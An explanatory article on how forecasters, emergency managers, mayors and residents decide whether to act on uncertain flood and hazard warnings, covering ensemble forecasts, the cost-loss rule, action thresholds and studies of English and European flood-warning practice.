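# How people and organisations act on uncertain hazard warnings

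## What is an uncertain hazard warning, and who has to act on it?

A hazard warning is a message to particular people that a flood, storm, wildfire or other danger may harm them, usually with advice on what to do. Nearly every warning relies on a forecast, which can be wrong. A river that is forecast to flood may stay within its banks, or it may rise faster than predicted. The people who receive the warning have to decide what to do before they know whether the forecast is right. Some, such as officials who close roads, act for others, but most act only for themselves and their households.

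The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations body for weather and water services, notes in its guidelines on impact-based forecasting that many severe events kill people and destroy property even when national services forecast them well and send out accurate warnings in time. Much of the loss therefore depends on what people do between the forecast and the event.

### Forecast, warning and alert

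A forecast describes what forecasters expect a hazard to do, such as how high a river will rise at a certain bridge on Sunday morning. *Alert and Warning Frameworks in the Context of Early Warning Systems*, a survey of more than 150 systems around the world, uses R. Hamilton's work on geological hazards to distinguish forecasts from warnings: scientists make forecasts, and government officials use them to issue warnings, which recommend or order an action. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of flooding, whoever issues warnings has to decide whether that is high enough to justify one.

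"Alert" has no settled meaning. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), an American review of the field, defines an alert as a message that something significant has happened or may happen. A warning usually follows, describing the event and the protective action to take, which is anything done to reduce harm before or during the event. The review says the two often overlap, since a warning can also be the first thing that gets someone's attention. Britain's weather service, the Met Office, once used "alert" for messages issued more than 24 hours ahead and "warning" for those issued within 24 hours. In many Latin American countries, a red alert means that the event has already struck.

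Official scales differ just as much. Most of the systems in the survey have three or four levels, often in traffic-light colours, but the levels may stand for the severity of the event, its likelihood, the time left before it arrives or a measured threshold it has passed. An orange flood warning can therefore indicate severity in one country and likelihood in another.

Some scales do build the uncertainty into the label. In the United States, a "watch" means the risk of a hazardous event has risen significantly, but whether, where or when it will happen is still uncertain. A "warning" means the event is under way, imminent or very probable. In England, the Environment Agency's *Flood alerts and warnings* explains a similar scale for floods to residents. A flood alert means flooding is possible, and usually comes 2 to 12 hours before it. A flood warning means the agency expects flooding, and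 usually comes 30 minutes to 2 hours before. A severe flood warning means danger to life. The time between a warning and the event is called the lead time, and on the English scale greater certainty comes with a much shorter lead time.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Forecasters predict river floods by running several models in sequence, and errors enter at every stage. A weather model predicts rain, a second model estimates how much of that rain will run off the land, and often a third estimates how high the river will rise and where it will spread.

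Uncertainty in a flood forecast begins with the initial data. Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere, and small errors in its starting state grow as the forecast runs further ahead. Boelee, Lumbroso and colleagues (2017), in *A review of the understanding of uncertainty in a flood forecasting system*, single out soil moisture and snow cover as starting conditions that forecasters know poorly, though both affect how much rain ends up in the river. River flow is also an estimate, because a gauge measures the water level and hydrologists convert that level into a flow with a fitted curve that has errors of its own.

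The model also adds uncertainty because it simplifies the processes it represents. Boelee and colleagues cite a comparison in which researchers ran eleven global water models on identical data and got yearly totals between 290 and 457 millimetres, depending on how each model divided water between evaporation and runoff.

The last source of uncertainty is the local effect of the hazard. The shape of the channel, the vegetation on the floodplain and the failure of a flood bank can all determine which streets flood, and forecasters seldom have enough local measurements to estimate these accurately. *Propagation of hydro-meteorological uncertainty in a model cascade framework to inundation prediction* traced errors from a rainfall model through a catchment model to the depth of the floodwater, and found that they combined in a complex way from one model to the next.

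Weather services estimate part of this uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of model runs from slightly different starting points. The more the runs diverge, the less confident forecasters are in the outcome.

Counting the runs gives a probabilistic forecast, which states the chance of each outcome instead of predicting a single one. The Met Office's *Understanding ensemble forecasting* gives an example in which 6 out of 24 runs produce more than 5 millimetres of rain at some place, so the estimated chance is 25%. That figure is not exact, and the Met Office corrects its percentages statistically against past performance. One event cannot prove such a forecast right or wrong, because an outcome given a 25% chance should fail to occur three times in four. Only a long record of forecasts can show whether the percentages are reliable.

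The percentage may also leave out some sources of uncertainty. The European Flood Awareness System, as Boelee and colleagues described it in 2017, ran ensembles of weather forecasts through one river model, so the spread of results reflected uncertainty about the weather but not about the river model or the local channel.

### Two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong

Somebody either issues a warning or doesn't, and the event either happens or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The numbers in the table come from the tornado predictions that John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made in 1884, one of the earliest sets of forecasts that anyone checked this way.

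| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit (28) | False alarm (72) |
| **No warning** | Miss (23) | Correct silence (2,680) |

EUMeTrain's *What is a contingency table?*, a training page for European forecasters, calls the last cell "correct non-events". For a rare hazard, this cell holds far more cases than the others, so the overall share of correct forecasts is a poor guide. Finley was right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. If he had predicted "no tornado" every time, and so never warned anyone, he would have been right 98.2% of the time.

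An action threshold is the probability at which a given person or organisation starts to act. For a forecasting centre, the act is issuing a warning. Suppose that over some years a centre gives a town a 20% chance of flooding on 50 occasions and a 60% chance on 10, and that its percentages are reliable, so 10 floods follow the 20% forecasts and 6 follow the 60% forecasts. If the centre warns only at 60%, it issues 10 warnings, of which 6 are hits and 4 are false alarms, and it misses 10 floods. If it lowers the threshold to 20% with the same forecasts, it issues 60 warnings and misses no floods, but 44 of the warnings are false alarms, 40 more than before.

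Real forecasts and warnings show the same trade-off. *Common Verification Methods*, from the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR, looks at a set of temperature forecasts that missed several extreme lows. Forecasting ten degrees too cold would have caught all but one of them but dramatically increased false alarms. US tornado warnings changed in the opposite direction in 2012, when the share of warnings that were false alarms fell, as did the share of tornadoes with a warning in advance. Brooks and Correia (2018), who report this in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, link the change to shorter default warnings and an apparent new emphasis on avoiding false alarms.

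Unlike moving the warning threshold, improving the forecast can reduce false alarms and missed events at the same time. The right threshold depends on what protection costs compared with the loss it prevents.

### One flood forecast along the warning chain

The warning chain is the sequence of people and organisations through which a forecast becomes a warning and then an action. According to the *Warning Value Chain Glossary*, a reference list for researchers who study warnings, failure in one component of an early warning system can cause the whole system to fail.

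Huang, van Werkhoven and DeBree (2026), in *In Their Shoes*, built a role-playing exercise around the first links for a hydrology conference in May 2026. It is set in Hanalei, a small town on the north shore of Kauai, Hawaii. The town lies under steep mountains in a basin of only 49 square kilometres, so rain reaches the river almost at once. The only highway to the rest of the island has single-lane bridges and runs below slopes prone to landslides. About 7,500 people live along the north shore, and tourists who don't know the terrain can double that number on a given day.

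Some players play the local forecast office. At 3 a.m. on a Saturday, their official forecast is for showers and thundershowers, with 0.23 inches of rain (about 6 millimetres) over twelve hours at nearby Princeville. By 9 p.m. the chance of thundershowers on the windward side is about 100%, but the predicted amount has fallen to 0.20 inches. At midnight the Princeville figure is missing. At 1 a.m. on Sunday, the forecasters must decide whether they are confident enough to issue a flash flood warning before the rain intensifies. If they wait for the river gauges to remove the doubt, they use up the lead time.

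The exercise gives their decision to players acting as the emergency manager, the official who plans for and coordinates the response to a hazard in a given area. This official has reason to close the Hanalei bridge if crossing it risks death or serious injury, to prepare an evacuation if there is an imminent threat to life, and to carry it out if the threat is confirmed, with the National Guard if necessary. Waiting for confirmation is a problem in a town like this one, because the only road may already be impassable by then.

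Other agencies also tie their early steps to probability. In Guatemala's four-colour scheme, which the survey of warning systems reproduces, yellow means "some probability" of an event, and staff of the national disaster agency check that equipment and people are available. Orange means a high probability, and staff start to move them. The reasoning, which Scolobig, Potter and colleagues (2022) give in *Connecting Warning with Decision and Action*, is that cheap measures are still worth taking while confidence is low if they make later action unnecessary or prepare for costlier action.

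The emergency manager may also read the warning differently from the person who wrote it. Scolobig and colleagues report a test in which Argentina's weather service gave several decision-makers the same written warning and asked each to map the affected area independently, and the maps differed widely. The service later redesigned its warnings around maps and colours and published the thresholds at which it issues them.

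In many places the emergency manager can only advise, and a mayor or another elected official has to order an evacuation. National law largely determines who holds which power, so the arrangement varies between countries. The mayor rarely sees the ensemble forecast and more often receives a briefing and a recommendation, while also having to run the town.

Broadcasters carry the warning to most of the people it concerns, since the public gets its weather information mainly from the media and private companies and seldom from the official source. They may shorten or reword it. Alerts sent to mobile phones can bypass broadcasters, and sometimes local officials too. The National Academies counted only 387 wireless emergency alerts from American state and local governments up to August 2016, while the National Weather Service had sent about two million. Alerts were then limited to 90 characters,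 which left little room for a probability, though regulators were about to raise the limit to 360.

Residents are at the end of the warning chain. According to Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, two American researchers cited in the survey of warning systems, residents can be expected to act only after they receive the message, understand it, believe it and conclude that it applies to them. Residents also look outside and watch what their neighbours do, but they may see or hear little of a flash flood at night or over the noise of heavy rain.

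The table sets out the whole chain for a river town of this kind.

| Who | What they must decide | By when | What a false alarm costs | What a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting centre | Whether to issue a warning, and for which area | Before the heaviest rain, and early enough for everyone below to act | Needless disruption for others; some of its own credibility | People start to respond late or not at all |
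| Emergency manager | Whether to close roads, call out crews and prepare an evacuation | Before water or landslides cut the way out | Overtime, blocked traffic, crews in the wrong place | Drivers caught at crossings; rescues in place of an evacuation |
| Mayor | Whether to order people out and close schools | While there is still time to travel safely | Lost trade and wages; complaints from voters | Deaths, and blame for the delay |
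| Broadcaster | Whether to interrupt programmes, and in what words | Within minutes of receiving the warning | Alarm among people who were never at risk | An audience that hears nothing in time |
| Resident | Whether to leave, move upstairs or protect belongings | Before water reaches the door or the road | A lost night or a day's pay | Injury, death or the loss of a home |

The consequences of acting or waiting are uneven, and can fall on people other than the decision-maker. If a forecaster warns too readily, other people's shops close, and if a mayor waits too long, other people are caught in the flood. The same forecast can therefore justify action by one person in the warning chain and waiting by another, even when everyone understands it perfectly. A resident can move photographs upstairs on a slim chance of flooding, but a mayor will want a higher probability before evacuating a hospital.

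### Classifying the people who respond

A table of that kind, called a role-based typology, classifies responses by the job or position of the person responding. Researchers build one by listing the positions in the chain and recording the duties, information and deadlines attached to each. Scolobig and colleagues use a shorter version with three groups: professional emergency managers, people who have an emergency role within a wider job, and the great majority, members of the public who are responsible only for themselves, their families and their businesses. The first two groups usually want more detail about the hazard itself, while members of the public mostly want to know how it will affect them and what they should do.

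Such a list helps a forecasting centre decide what to tell a mayor and when, but it cannot explain why one mayor acts hours before another who has the same powers and the same forecast.

A profile-based typology classifies responses by shared attitudes or behaviour, regardless of people's jobs. To build one, researchers give many people the same questions or scenarios and group those who answer alike, often using statistical methods called cluster analysis. A cautious mayor may end up in the same group as a cautious fire officer, but in a different group from the mayor of the next town. This can happen with the five profiles that researchers have described in the Vidourle river basin in southern France.

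## When is it worth acting on a warning that may be wrong?

Meteorologists usually use the cost-loss model to work out whether acting early on a warning would cost a town less than waiting. The model compares the certain cost of protection with the uncertain loss from doing nothing.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss L if a flood comes. Acting costs C whether or not the flood comes, while doing nothing costs p × L on average, where p is the probability of a flood. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, so the action threshold for p is C/L, the cost-loss ratio.

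Suppose a town can prevent £200,000 of flood damage by putting up temporary barriers for £20,000. A nearby building contractor would have to spend £50,000 clearing a riverside site to save £100,000 of equipment. Over the years, both receive 100 forecasts of a 30% chance of flooding. If the forecasts are reliable, 30 floods follow.

| | Town | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of protection (C) | £20,000 | £50,000 |
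| Loss it prevents (L) | £200,000 | £100,000 |
| Action threshold (C/L) | 10% | 50% |
| Total cost of always acting | £2.0 million | £5.0 million |
| Total cost of never acting | £6.0 million | £3.0 million |
| Total cost with perfect foresight | £0.6 million | £1.5 million |

The town should act on every one of these forecasts, even though 70 of them will be false alarms, and the contractor should act on none. Both will sometimes regret following the rule, because it leads to a lower total cost only over many decisions.

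Suppose that neither sees the forecast, and both rely on a public warning that the authorities issue only when the chance of flooding is above 50%. This suits the contractor, but the town receives no warning on any of the 100 occasions and pays £6.0 million instead of £2.0 million. Lowering the public threshold to 10% would help the town, but a contractor who obeyed every warning would then pay £5.0 million instead of £3.0 million.

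If the authorities publish the percentage, each person or organisation can apply their own threshold for acting. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine probabilities, points out that the true probability gives every user the lowest attainable cost, whatever their cost-loss ratio.

### What a forecast is worth

The American meteorologist Allan Murphy was publishing on the cost-loss ratio by the 1960s. In 1977 he showed that completely reliable probability forecasts are worth more than yes-or-no forecasts, whatever the user's ratio. David Richardson applied the model in 2000 to ensemble forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

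Researchers now measure a forecast's worth by its relative economic value, which is 0 if the forecast saves its user no more than knowing how often the event usually happens, and 1 if it saves as much as a perfect forecast would. In the earlier example of 50 forecasts at 20% and 10 at 60%, a contractor who acts only at 60% pays for protection 10 times and suffers 10 unprotected floods, which costs £1.5 million in total. Never acting would cost £1.6 million over the 16 floods, and acting on perfect forecasts would cost £0.8 million. The forecasts therefore save £0.1 million of a possible £0.8 million, a relative economic value of one eighth.

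The percentages save the town nothing on those 60 occasions, because both are above its threshold and it would put up its barriers anyway. A forecast has economic value only if it can change what its user does. This is why, as CAWCR notes, value peaks for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the usual frequency of the event. Without a forecast, these users have no reason to prefer acting to waiting.

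Ensembles help more users than single forecasts do. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) found that, for unusually warm conditions one day ahead, the single forecast had value only for users whose protection costs between 6% and 56% of the potential loss, while the ensemble had value between 1% and 71%. The users who gained most were therefore those whose protection is cheap relative to the loss and those whose protection costs more than half of it. *Decisions decisions* likewise found ECMWF's ensemble worth more than its single high-resolution forecast at every ratio of cost to loss.

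Published values can overstate how useful a forecast is. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) and *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, report the best result for each ratio after testing many thresholds. The road-icing study calls this potential value, because a road manager has to choose a threshold before the winter starts.

The rule also fails if the percentages are wrong. If the town has only 5 floods after its 100 forecasts of 30%, it spends £2.0 million to prevent £1.0 million of damage. *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module for transformer frost nowcasting without leaf-sensor inputs* (2026) therefore corrected its frost probabilities against past outcomes before applying the rule. Flood probabilities are harder to correct because a river may produce too few floods to check them against.

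### The official's private threshold

The rule so far assumes that whoever decides also pays, but what a mayor personally risks is mostly complaints or blame.

Suppose a false alarm causes the official a loss of F and a miss causes a loss of M, in whatever units the official cares about, and a correct decision causes no loss. If the hazard has probability p, the average loss is (1 − p) × F from acting and p × M from waiting. Acting therefore has the lower average loss when p is greater than F/(F+M).

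The same formula gives the town's threshold. A false alarm wastes £20,000 of the town's money, and a miss costs it £180,000 more than acting would have, which is nine times as much. A mayor who minds a miss nine times as much as a false alarm will therefore act at the town's threshold of 10%. The table shows the results for other mayors.

| What the mayor fears | F | M | Private threshold | Result for the town |
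|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints as much as blame for a miss | 1 | 1 | 50% | At 30%, the mayor waits, which costs the town £60,000 on average when barriers would cost £20,000 |
| A miss nine times as much | 1 | 9 | 10% | The mayor acts when the town would want it |
| A miss far more than anything else | 1 | 49 | 2% | At 5%, the mayor spends £20,000 to prevent an average loss of £10,000 |

This is a simple model with invented numbers. Real officials also care about residents, not just their own careers, and may win credit for a warning that proves right. But the model does show how a mayor can understand the forecast perfectly and still choose badly for the town, either by acting when they shouldn't or by failing to act when they should.

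There is some evidence that such pressures matter. Michaels (2014), in *Probabilistic forecasting and the reshaping of flood risk management*, describes national forecasting agencies in Europe that worried about being held responsible if they used early alerts from the European flood system and the alerts proved wrong. Agencies with a legal duty of public safety also required high confidence before issuing flood warnings, which was easier to reach in the last 48 hours. Fear of blame for false alarms could explain this focus on the last two days, but so could the agencies' traditional job of supporting evacuations.

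### Limits of the cost-loss rule

Some losses have no agreed price. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) reports finding no weather-related decision that anyone had explicitly written as a cost function. Deaths are the hardest loss to price, but the rule needs only the ratio of C to L, so both can be counted in lives. Dale, Ji and colleagues (2013), in *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in flood incident management*, give the example of weighing the deaths an evacuation may prevent against those it may cause. If moving a hospital's patients would kill one of them on average, and leaving them in a flood would kill 20, the threshold for moving them is a 5% chance of flooding. This calculation leaves out money and requires estimates of both death tolls.

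Protection also seldom prevents all the damage, so L should include only the loss it does prevent. If the town's barriers stop only a quarter of the £200,000 damage, the threshold rises from 10% to 40%, and a 30% forecast no longer justifies them. Dale and Wicks (2013), in *Decision-making with probabilistic flood forecasts*, assume that a flood warning prevents 9% of the damage when it comes less than eight hours ahead, and 19% when it comes earlier. In their example, warning a community with 15 homes at risk costs about £10,000, mostly spent by residents and businesses on precautions, and prevents £45,000 of damage, which gives a threshold of 22%. On the same figures, a warning more than eight hours ahead would prevent about £94,000 of damage and lower the threshold to about 11%, so earlier warnings can be worth issuing with less certainty.

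Averages can mislead someone who cannot afford the worst outcome. The University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* course notes warn that a catastrophe may ruin the user even when its probability is below the cost-loss ratio. A shopkeeper who can protect £100,000 of stock for £10,000 has a threshold of 10%, so under the rule a 5% forecast does not justify acting. But if the shopkeeper has no insurance and only £60,000 in savings, a flood would end the business before money saved on other forecasts could make up the loss. Paying £10,000 to avoid an average loss of £5,000 is then reasonable, for the same reason that people buy insurance.

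Finally, the rule compares acting now with never acting, but there may be time to wait for another forecast. Suppose the town has a 30% forecast today, and tomorrow's forecast has a one-in-three chance of being 80% and will otherwise be 5%. Putting up barriers today costs £20,000. If the town waits and puts them up only after an 80% forecast, it pays about £13,300 on average, half for barriers and half for floods that follow a 5% forecast. Waiting is cheaper, even though 30% is well above the town's threshold.

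That result depends on what the town can still do tomorrow. If barriers cost twice as much tomorrow, waiting costs the same as acting today. If the town then has time to prevent only half the damage, waiting costs £40,000 on average, twice as much as acting today.

### Cheap actions first

A town can often pay a little to keep the option of acting later. If putting crews on standby costs £1,000 and keeps full protection possible tomorrow, waiting costs about £14,300 on average, compared with £20,000 for acting today and £40,000 for waiting unprepared. Standby may also suit people who fear ruin, because it lets them respond to a small chance of it without paying for full protection.

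Each step has its own cost and so its own threshold. Dale and colleagues worked out such a sequence with forecasters for the Colne Barrier, which protects Colchester in eastern England from tidal surges. At a 4% chance of flooding, or one run in an ensemble of 24, forecasters discuss the outlook with colleagues and informally check who is available. At 12.5%, or three runs, they formally check the duty rosters. The team chose 12.5% arbitrarily, reasoning that a low threshold would do because these steps cost so little.

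On 2 November 2010, eight of the 24 forecast runs showed the water above the flooding level six and a half days later. That 33% chance was enough for both steps, but the threat faded in later forecasts. Acting on it would have taken some telephone calls and staff time.

The forecasts available in England and Wales suit a staged response. The Flood Forecasting Centre's *About us* page lists an outlook for 6 to 30 days ahead, a five-day flood forecast and a summer service for the next three hours. Staff can use the early forecasts to prepare, and wait for the later ones before taking costly or disruptive steps. This works less well when a flood develops within hours, or when the main action, such as evacuating a hospital, has to start early.

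### The Environment Agency's framework

Between 2009 and 2013, England's Environment Agency tried to make the cost-loss rule usable by duty officers during a flood. The project, SC090032, produced three methods.

- **Basic:** staff with local knowledge choose a probability threshold for each action. This suits cheap early steps such as drawing up a rota.
- **Simplified:** staff divide the cost of the action by the damage it would prevent, and use the result as the threshold. Closing a sluice for £6,000 to protect £300,000 of property gives 2%.
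- **Detailed:** a computer estimates the damage the action would prevent in each run of the ensemble, averages the results and compares the average with the cost.

The detailed method accounts for how severe each possible flood would be. In one Colne example, nine of 24 runs exceeded the flooding level, some by a few millimetres and others by up to four centimetres. Closing the barrier would cost £4,000 and prevent an average of £101,144 in damage, so it was clearly worth closing. Simply counting the runs above that level would treat all nine alike, and could lead an officer to ignore a small chance of a disastrous flood.

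An officer may overrule the result of any method, but must record why. Dale and Wicks list reasons for overruling it, especially in marginal cases. Recent false alarms may justify holding back, in case residents have stopped paying attention. A recent flood, a missed event or a music festival on the floodplain may justify acting. Some of these circumstances change the real costs and benefits of acting, but officials can also use them to justify decisions driven by private fears. A written record at least lets others check the reasoning. The guide also suggests asking residents at what probability they would like a warning.

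The thresholds depend heavily on uncertain estimates. For the Thames Barrier, the team considered only nine riverside areas in west London and assumed that each closure cost £100,000. The threshold ranged from 16% to 50%, depending mainly on the water level at which homes were assumed to flood. With the team's upper estimate of £318,500 per closure, the range would rise to between 51% and more than 100%, so closing the barrier for these areas alone might never be worth the cost. Dale and colleagues advise giving a forecast little weight when it falls within the threshold's range of uncertainty. At £100,000 per closure, a 30% forecast would therefore be little help in deciding whether to close the barrier, while a 70% forecast would support closing it.

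The trials tested the calculations more than the forecasts. At Bewdley on the River Severn, the available river forecasts were poor for all 12 events, so the team used the best one after adjusting it to resemble what had happened. Nobody tested the methods for deciding whether to issue river flood warnings either, because the forecasts were unreliable, though this decision affects residents most directly.

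The Environment Agency's 2021 page *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in flood management* still describes the methods as proofs of concept rather than fixed procedures. Arnal, Anspoks and colleagues studied the agency's move to probabilistic river forecasts and wrote in 2020 that there was still no ideal framework for using them in decisions. The daily forecast described in the Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement* guide uses a matrix of likelihood and impact, so a severe flood can rate as a serious risk at a lower probability than a minor one.

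## How do forecasters decide whether to issue a warning?

An ensemble forecast may give fifty different river levels for a town on a given night, and the forecaster must decide from these whether to issue a warning. Some forecasting centres decide by a rule fixed in advance. Others leave the decision to an officer, who compares several forecasts, considers what they know about the river and talks to colleagues.

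### Fixed thresholds

A fixed rule for issuing warnings from an ensemble forecast sets a river level and the share of runs that must exceed it. Suppose 30 of 50 runs take a river above 3.0 metres, where it floods a road. Twelve take it above 3.5 metres, where it reaches the first homes, and three take it above 4.0 metres, where it reaches the town centre. Four plausible rules give different results for this forecast.

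| Rule | Share of runs above the level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warn if half the runs pass 3.0 m | 60% | Warning |
| Warn if half the runs pass 3.5 m | 24% | No warning |
| Warn if a fifth of the runs pass 3.5 m | 24% | Warning |
| Warn if one run in twenty passes 4.0 m | 6% | Warning |

Whoever writes a warning rule makes much of the decision before any rain falls. The advantage is that an officer can apply the rule quickly at 3 a.m., and two officers with the same forecast will make the same decision.

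*Comparing flood forecasting and early warning systems in northwestern Europe* (Busker, Rodriguez Castro and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 experts in the parts of Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands that flooded in July 2021. Most forecasting centres there now use probabilistic forecasts, although some regional Dutch water authorities do not. The experts reported that agencies had improved their thresholds since the flood. Luxembourg and some German regions have an extra purple warning level for catastrophic events.

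The centres' forecasts range from 24–48 hours ahead in Flanders, Luxembourg and Rhineland-Palatinate to 15 days ahead in the Netherlands. Forecasters on a large, slow river can often wait for more forecast runs to agree before issuing a warning, unlike those at Hanalei.

A rule also uses the model's output without adjusting it. If a fallen tree is blocking a bridge, or the model usually predicts the peak too late on that river, the percentages will be wrong, and an experienced forecaster could correct them.

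### How duty officers in England decided

England's Environment Agency left much more to judgement. *Are we talking just a bit of water out of bank?* (Arnal, Anspoks and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with six of the agency's duty officers, held in pairs in the summer of 2018 at centres serving Yorkshire, the Thames area, and the Solent and South Downs. In each pair, a forecasting officer turned national forecasts into local ones and a warning officer decided whether to warn. Both had volunteered for the role on top of their ordinary jobs and were on call for a week at a time.

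The interviewer asked each pair what they would do before a possible flood, how they dealt with uncertainty, and how probabilistic forecasts would change their work. An agency staff member chose the six interviewees, all of them experienced. Their answers show in detail how such decisions can be made, but not how common any view was across the agency.

The forecasting officer first ran a single national weather forecast through a local river model. This gave one prediction of how the river would behave over the next five days, called the best estimate. When the rain was hard to predict, as with thundery showers, the officer also produced a reasonable worst case by running a "what if" forecast, for example with the next six hours' rainfall increased by 200%. The officer then judged how likely each forecast was.

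Under agency guidelines, officers were to base warnings on the best estimate and preparations on the worst case. In practice, they issued most warnings from nowcasts, which extend the latest radar and other readings a couple of hours ahead. An agency employee who helped with the study explained that warnings normally went out between 30 minutes and six hours ahead, while the best-estimate and worst-case scenarios generally covered two to five days ahead. A better five-day forecast would therefore mainly help with preparations, unless the agency also began to warn people earlier.

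Officers checked the model against a simpler method, which estimates the peak at one place from the peak already measured upstream. If both predicted a flood and more rain had fallen than in any earlier event, the decision was clear. If only the model predicted a flood, officers faced a borderline call that one staff member described as "really tricky".

Forecasters also corrected the model from experience. One forecasting officer said the forecast was always poor for some slow rivers, so staff routinely moved the predicted peak a day later and lowered it a little. Warning officers added information the model lacked, such as whether a channel was blocked, reports from volunteer flood wardens, and files on the highest past floods and the rain that caused them.

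When the two officers then talked, they could correct the same error twice. One warning officer said that an experienced colleague would probably have adjusted the forecast already, while someone else might just read out the figure on the screen. Suppose the model usually predicts a peak 20 centimetres too high. If each officer subtracts 20 centimetres without telling the other, the final estimate is 20 centimetres too low, and they may miss a flood.

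Staff covering one town would issue flood alerts on rainfall alone, while those covering another generally waited for the river to rise. Officers might base warnings for some thunderstorms on the worst case, though one admitted that this was "technically against procedure". One officer said staff in some areas were "jumpy" about being caught out again after the Boxing Day floods. A warning officer also described political or reputational pressure to be seen to act, even when the evidence might not support it.

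One warning officer felt "marked" on whether a flood followed each warning. The agency did not formally score its officers, but its database recorded whether a flood followed and whether the warning came too late. It did not record the forecast or the state of the catchment when the officer decided. Without those details, no one can tell a sensible warning at a 40% chance of flooding from a careless one at 5%, since both count as false alarms if the river stays in its banks. Such a record could make waiting look safer than it is, especially to someone who already expects criticism for false alarms.

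### What the officers hoped for and feared

The agency already had probabilistic forecasts for coastal floods and was developing them for rivers. The winter floods of 2019–20 gave it another reason to do so. Neil Ryan, a lead duty officer in Leeds, told Arnal and colleagues that small differences in where rain fell had large effects on rivers, and that two rainfall scenarios could not capture this. He thought running the whole ensemble through the river models would have given staff a better understanding of the risk.

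Several people interviewed in 2018 expected similar benefits. Officers in different centres chose their own "what if" forecasts, so a shared ensemble might make their decisions more consistent. It could show new staff the range of ways a river might respond. Moving people and equipment around the country takes a long time, and an ensemble could also justify starting earlier.

One forecasting officer said that runs within a couple of centimetres of each other would give more confidence that a river would stay below its threshold. A 2013 study by Ramos and colleagues, cited by Arnal and colleagues, likewise found that most of the decision-makers it studied across Europe used the ensemble to confirm the single forecast, and felt confused when the two disagreed. This wastes much of the ensemble's value, because disagreement should lead them to reconsider.

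Warning officers had the strongest fears about probabilistic forecasting. Forecasting officers expected to interpret a little more and change their wording, while warning officers expected to receive a range of outcomes and still have to decide whether to issue a warning. One warning officer described probabilistic forecasting as everyone else "pushing things down the line". The same officer warned that people would "walk away" if the pressure became too great, which is a real risk when the roles are voluntary.

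A forecasting officer raised the hardest case, a fast-responding river where only one scenario in a hundred suggests a warning. The percentage is clear, but it does not determine whether to issue one unless someone has already chosen a threshold.

Arnal and colleagues regard the worry that probabilities add "more uncertainty" as a misconception, because the ensemble only measures uncertainty that was already there. They are right that the river's behaviour was already uncertain, but the officers also worried about their workload and about who would have to answer for the decision. Training in probability would not remove those concerns. The researchers' other recommendations address them more directly: written guidance on how confident an officer should be before taking each action, a decision framework that officers help to design, and a period in which the old and new forecasts run side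 by side.

### How national forecasters received the European warnings

National agencies elsewhere in Europe had already faced the same problem, with probabilities produced outside the agency. The European Commission launched its flood alert project after the 2002 floods on the Elbe and Danube, according to PreventionWeb's *Summary report* on an early workshop with national forecasters. The project is now the European Flood Awareness System, which uses ensemble forecasts to alert national agencies several days ahead. Those agencies decide whether to warn anyone else.

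The European flood warning system's early alerts could be valuable. *Responding to Early Flood Warnings in the European Union* (Demeritt and Nobert, 2011) describes the severe floods of summer 2008 in Romania, Moldova and Ukraine. The system, then still experimental, issued the first warning on 20 July, giving a significant probability that all of Romania's major river basins would pass its highest alert level from 25 July.

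In *The European Flood Alert System and the communication, perception, and use* (2013), Demeritt, Nobert and colleagues studied how agencies used the system's alerts. They interviewed 69 forecasters, civil protection officials and policymakers in 17 countries and visited 25 forecasting centres. Forecasters generally welcomed the alerts as a "pre-alert", a reason to watch their rivers more closely. But in most cases the alerts alone did not lead to further preparations, or to earlier warnings for the public or emergency services.

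Watching more closely is a sensible first step that takes little effort, and interviews cannot show how often an earlier public warning would have been right. But if the agency only ever responds to a five-day alert by watching more closely, it gains little from getting the alert that early.

Some of the reluctance came from the forecasts. Medium-range ensembles were too coarse to show what would happen on a particular stretch of river, which is what national forecasters wanted to know. Governments also wanted earlier and more certain warnings, and Michaels points out that these demands conflict.

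Demeritt, Nobert and colleagues (2010), in *Challenges in communicating and using ensembles in operational flood forecasting*, found that forecasters also often doubted that recipients could understand ensemble forecasts or use them properly. The forecasters believed that civil protection authorities wanted a single forecast with a high degree of certainty.

These were forecasters' views of their users, and they may have been too pessimistic. Michaels concludes from *Informing operational flood management with ensemble predictions* (Nobert, Demeritt and Cloke, 2010), a study centred on Sweden, that civil protection authorities will use ensembles if they can see how these help them choose between their options. Users who ask for certainty may do so only because nobody has shown them what to do with a 30% chance.

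### Who should carry the uncertainty?

Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether forecasters should turn a probability into a decision for everyone, or give users the probability and let them decide.

The main argument for passing on the uncertainty is that users with different costs need different thresholds, as the town and the contractor did. A yes-or-no forecast also hides the forecaster's threshold without reducing the uncertainty. If a centre says "it will flood" whenever the chance passes 60%, a council that takes the words literally will be surprised by every false alarm. Michaels adds that people who receive no estimate of uncertainty make their own, sometimes with serious errors.

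Those who prefer a firm call reply that many users have neither the time nor the authority to choose a threshold. One English warning officer gave the example of local councils, for which weekend standby staff are a large expense. A council that hears "it is going to flood" can justify the spending, but if it hears "shades of grey", people may blame it for spending money when no flood comes or too little when one does. Forecasters also know their models' weaknesses better than councils do, and in England the law makes the Environment Agency responsible for managing flood risk from rivers and the sea.

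The forecast is only part of the council's problem. A council could agree before the winter that a 30% chance of flooding justifies going on standby, and publish the reason. It could then defend the cost after a false alarm without asking the forecaster to sound more certain than the evidence allows. This takes staff time and political agreement, which a small council may not have.

According to Michaels, a move to probabilistic forecasts may change who is responsible for deciding under uncertainty, and so who gets blamed. Forecasters and users can each have good reasons to want the other to decide. Either may also have a private threshold for acting, shaped by fear of blame, as in the mayor's case.

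Publishing a probability does not ensure that anyone will use it, even among experts. The European alerts went to national forecasters, who had far more training than a mayor or a shopkeeper, but they still mostly took no further action on the alerts alone.

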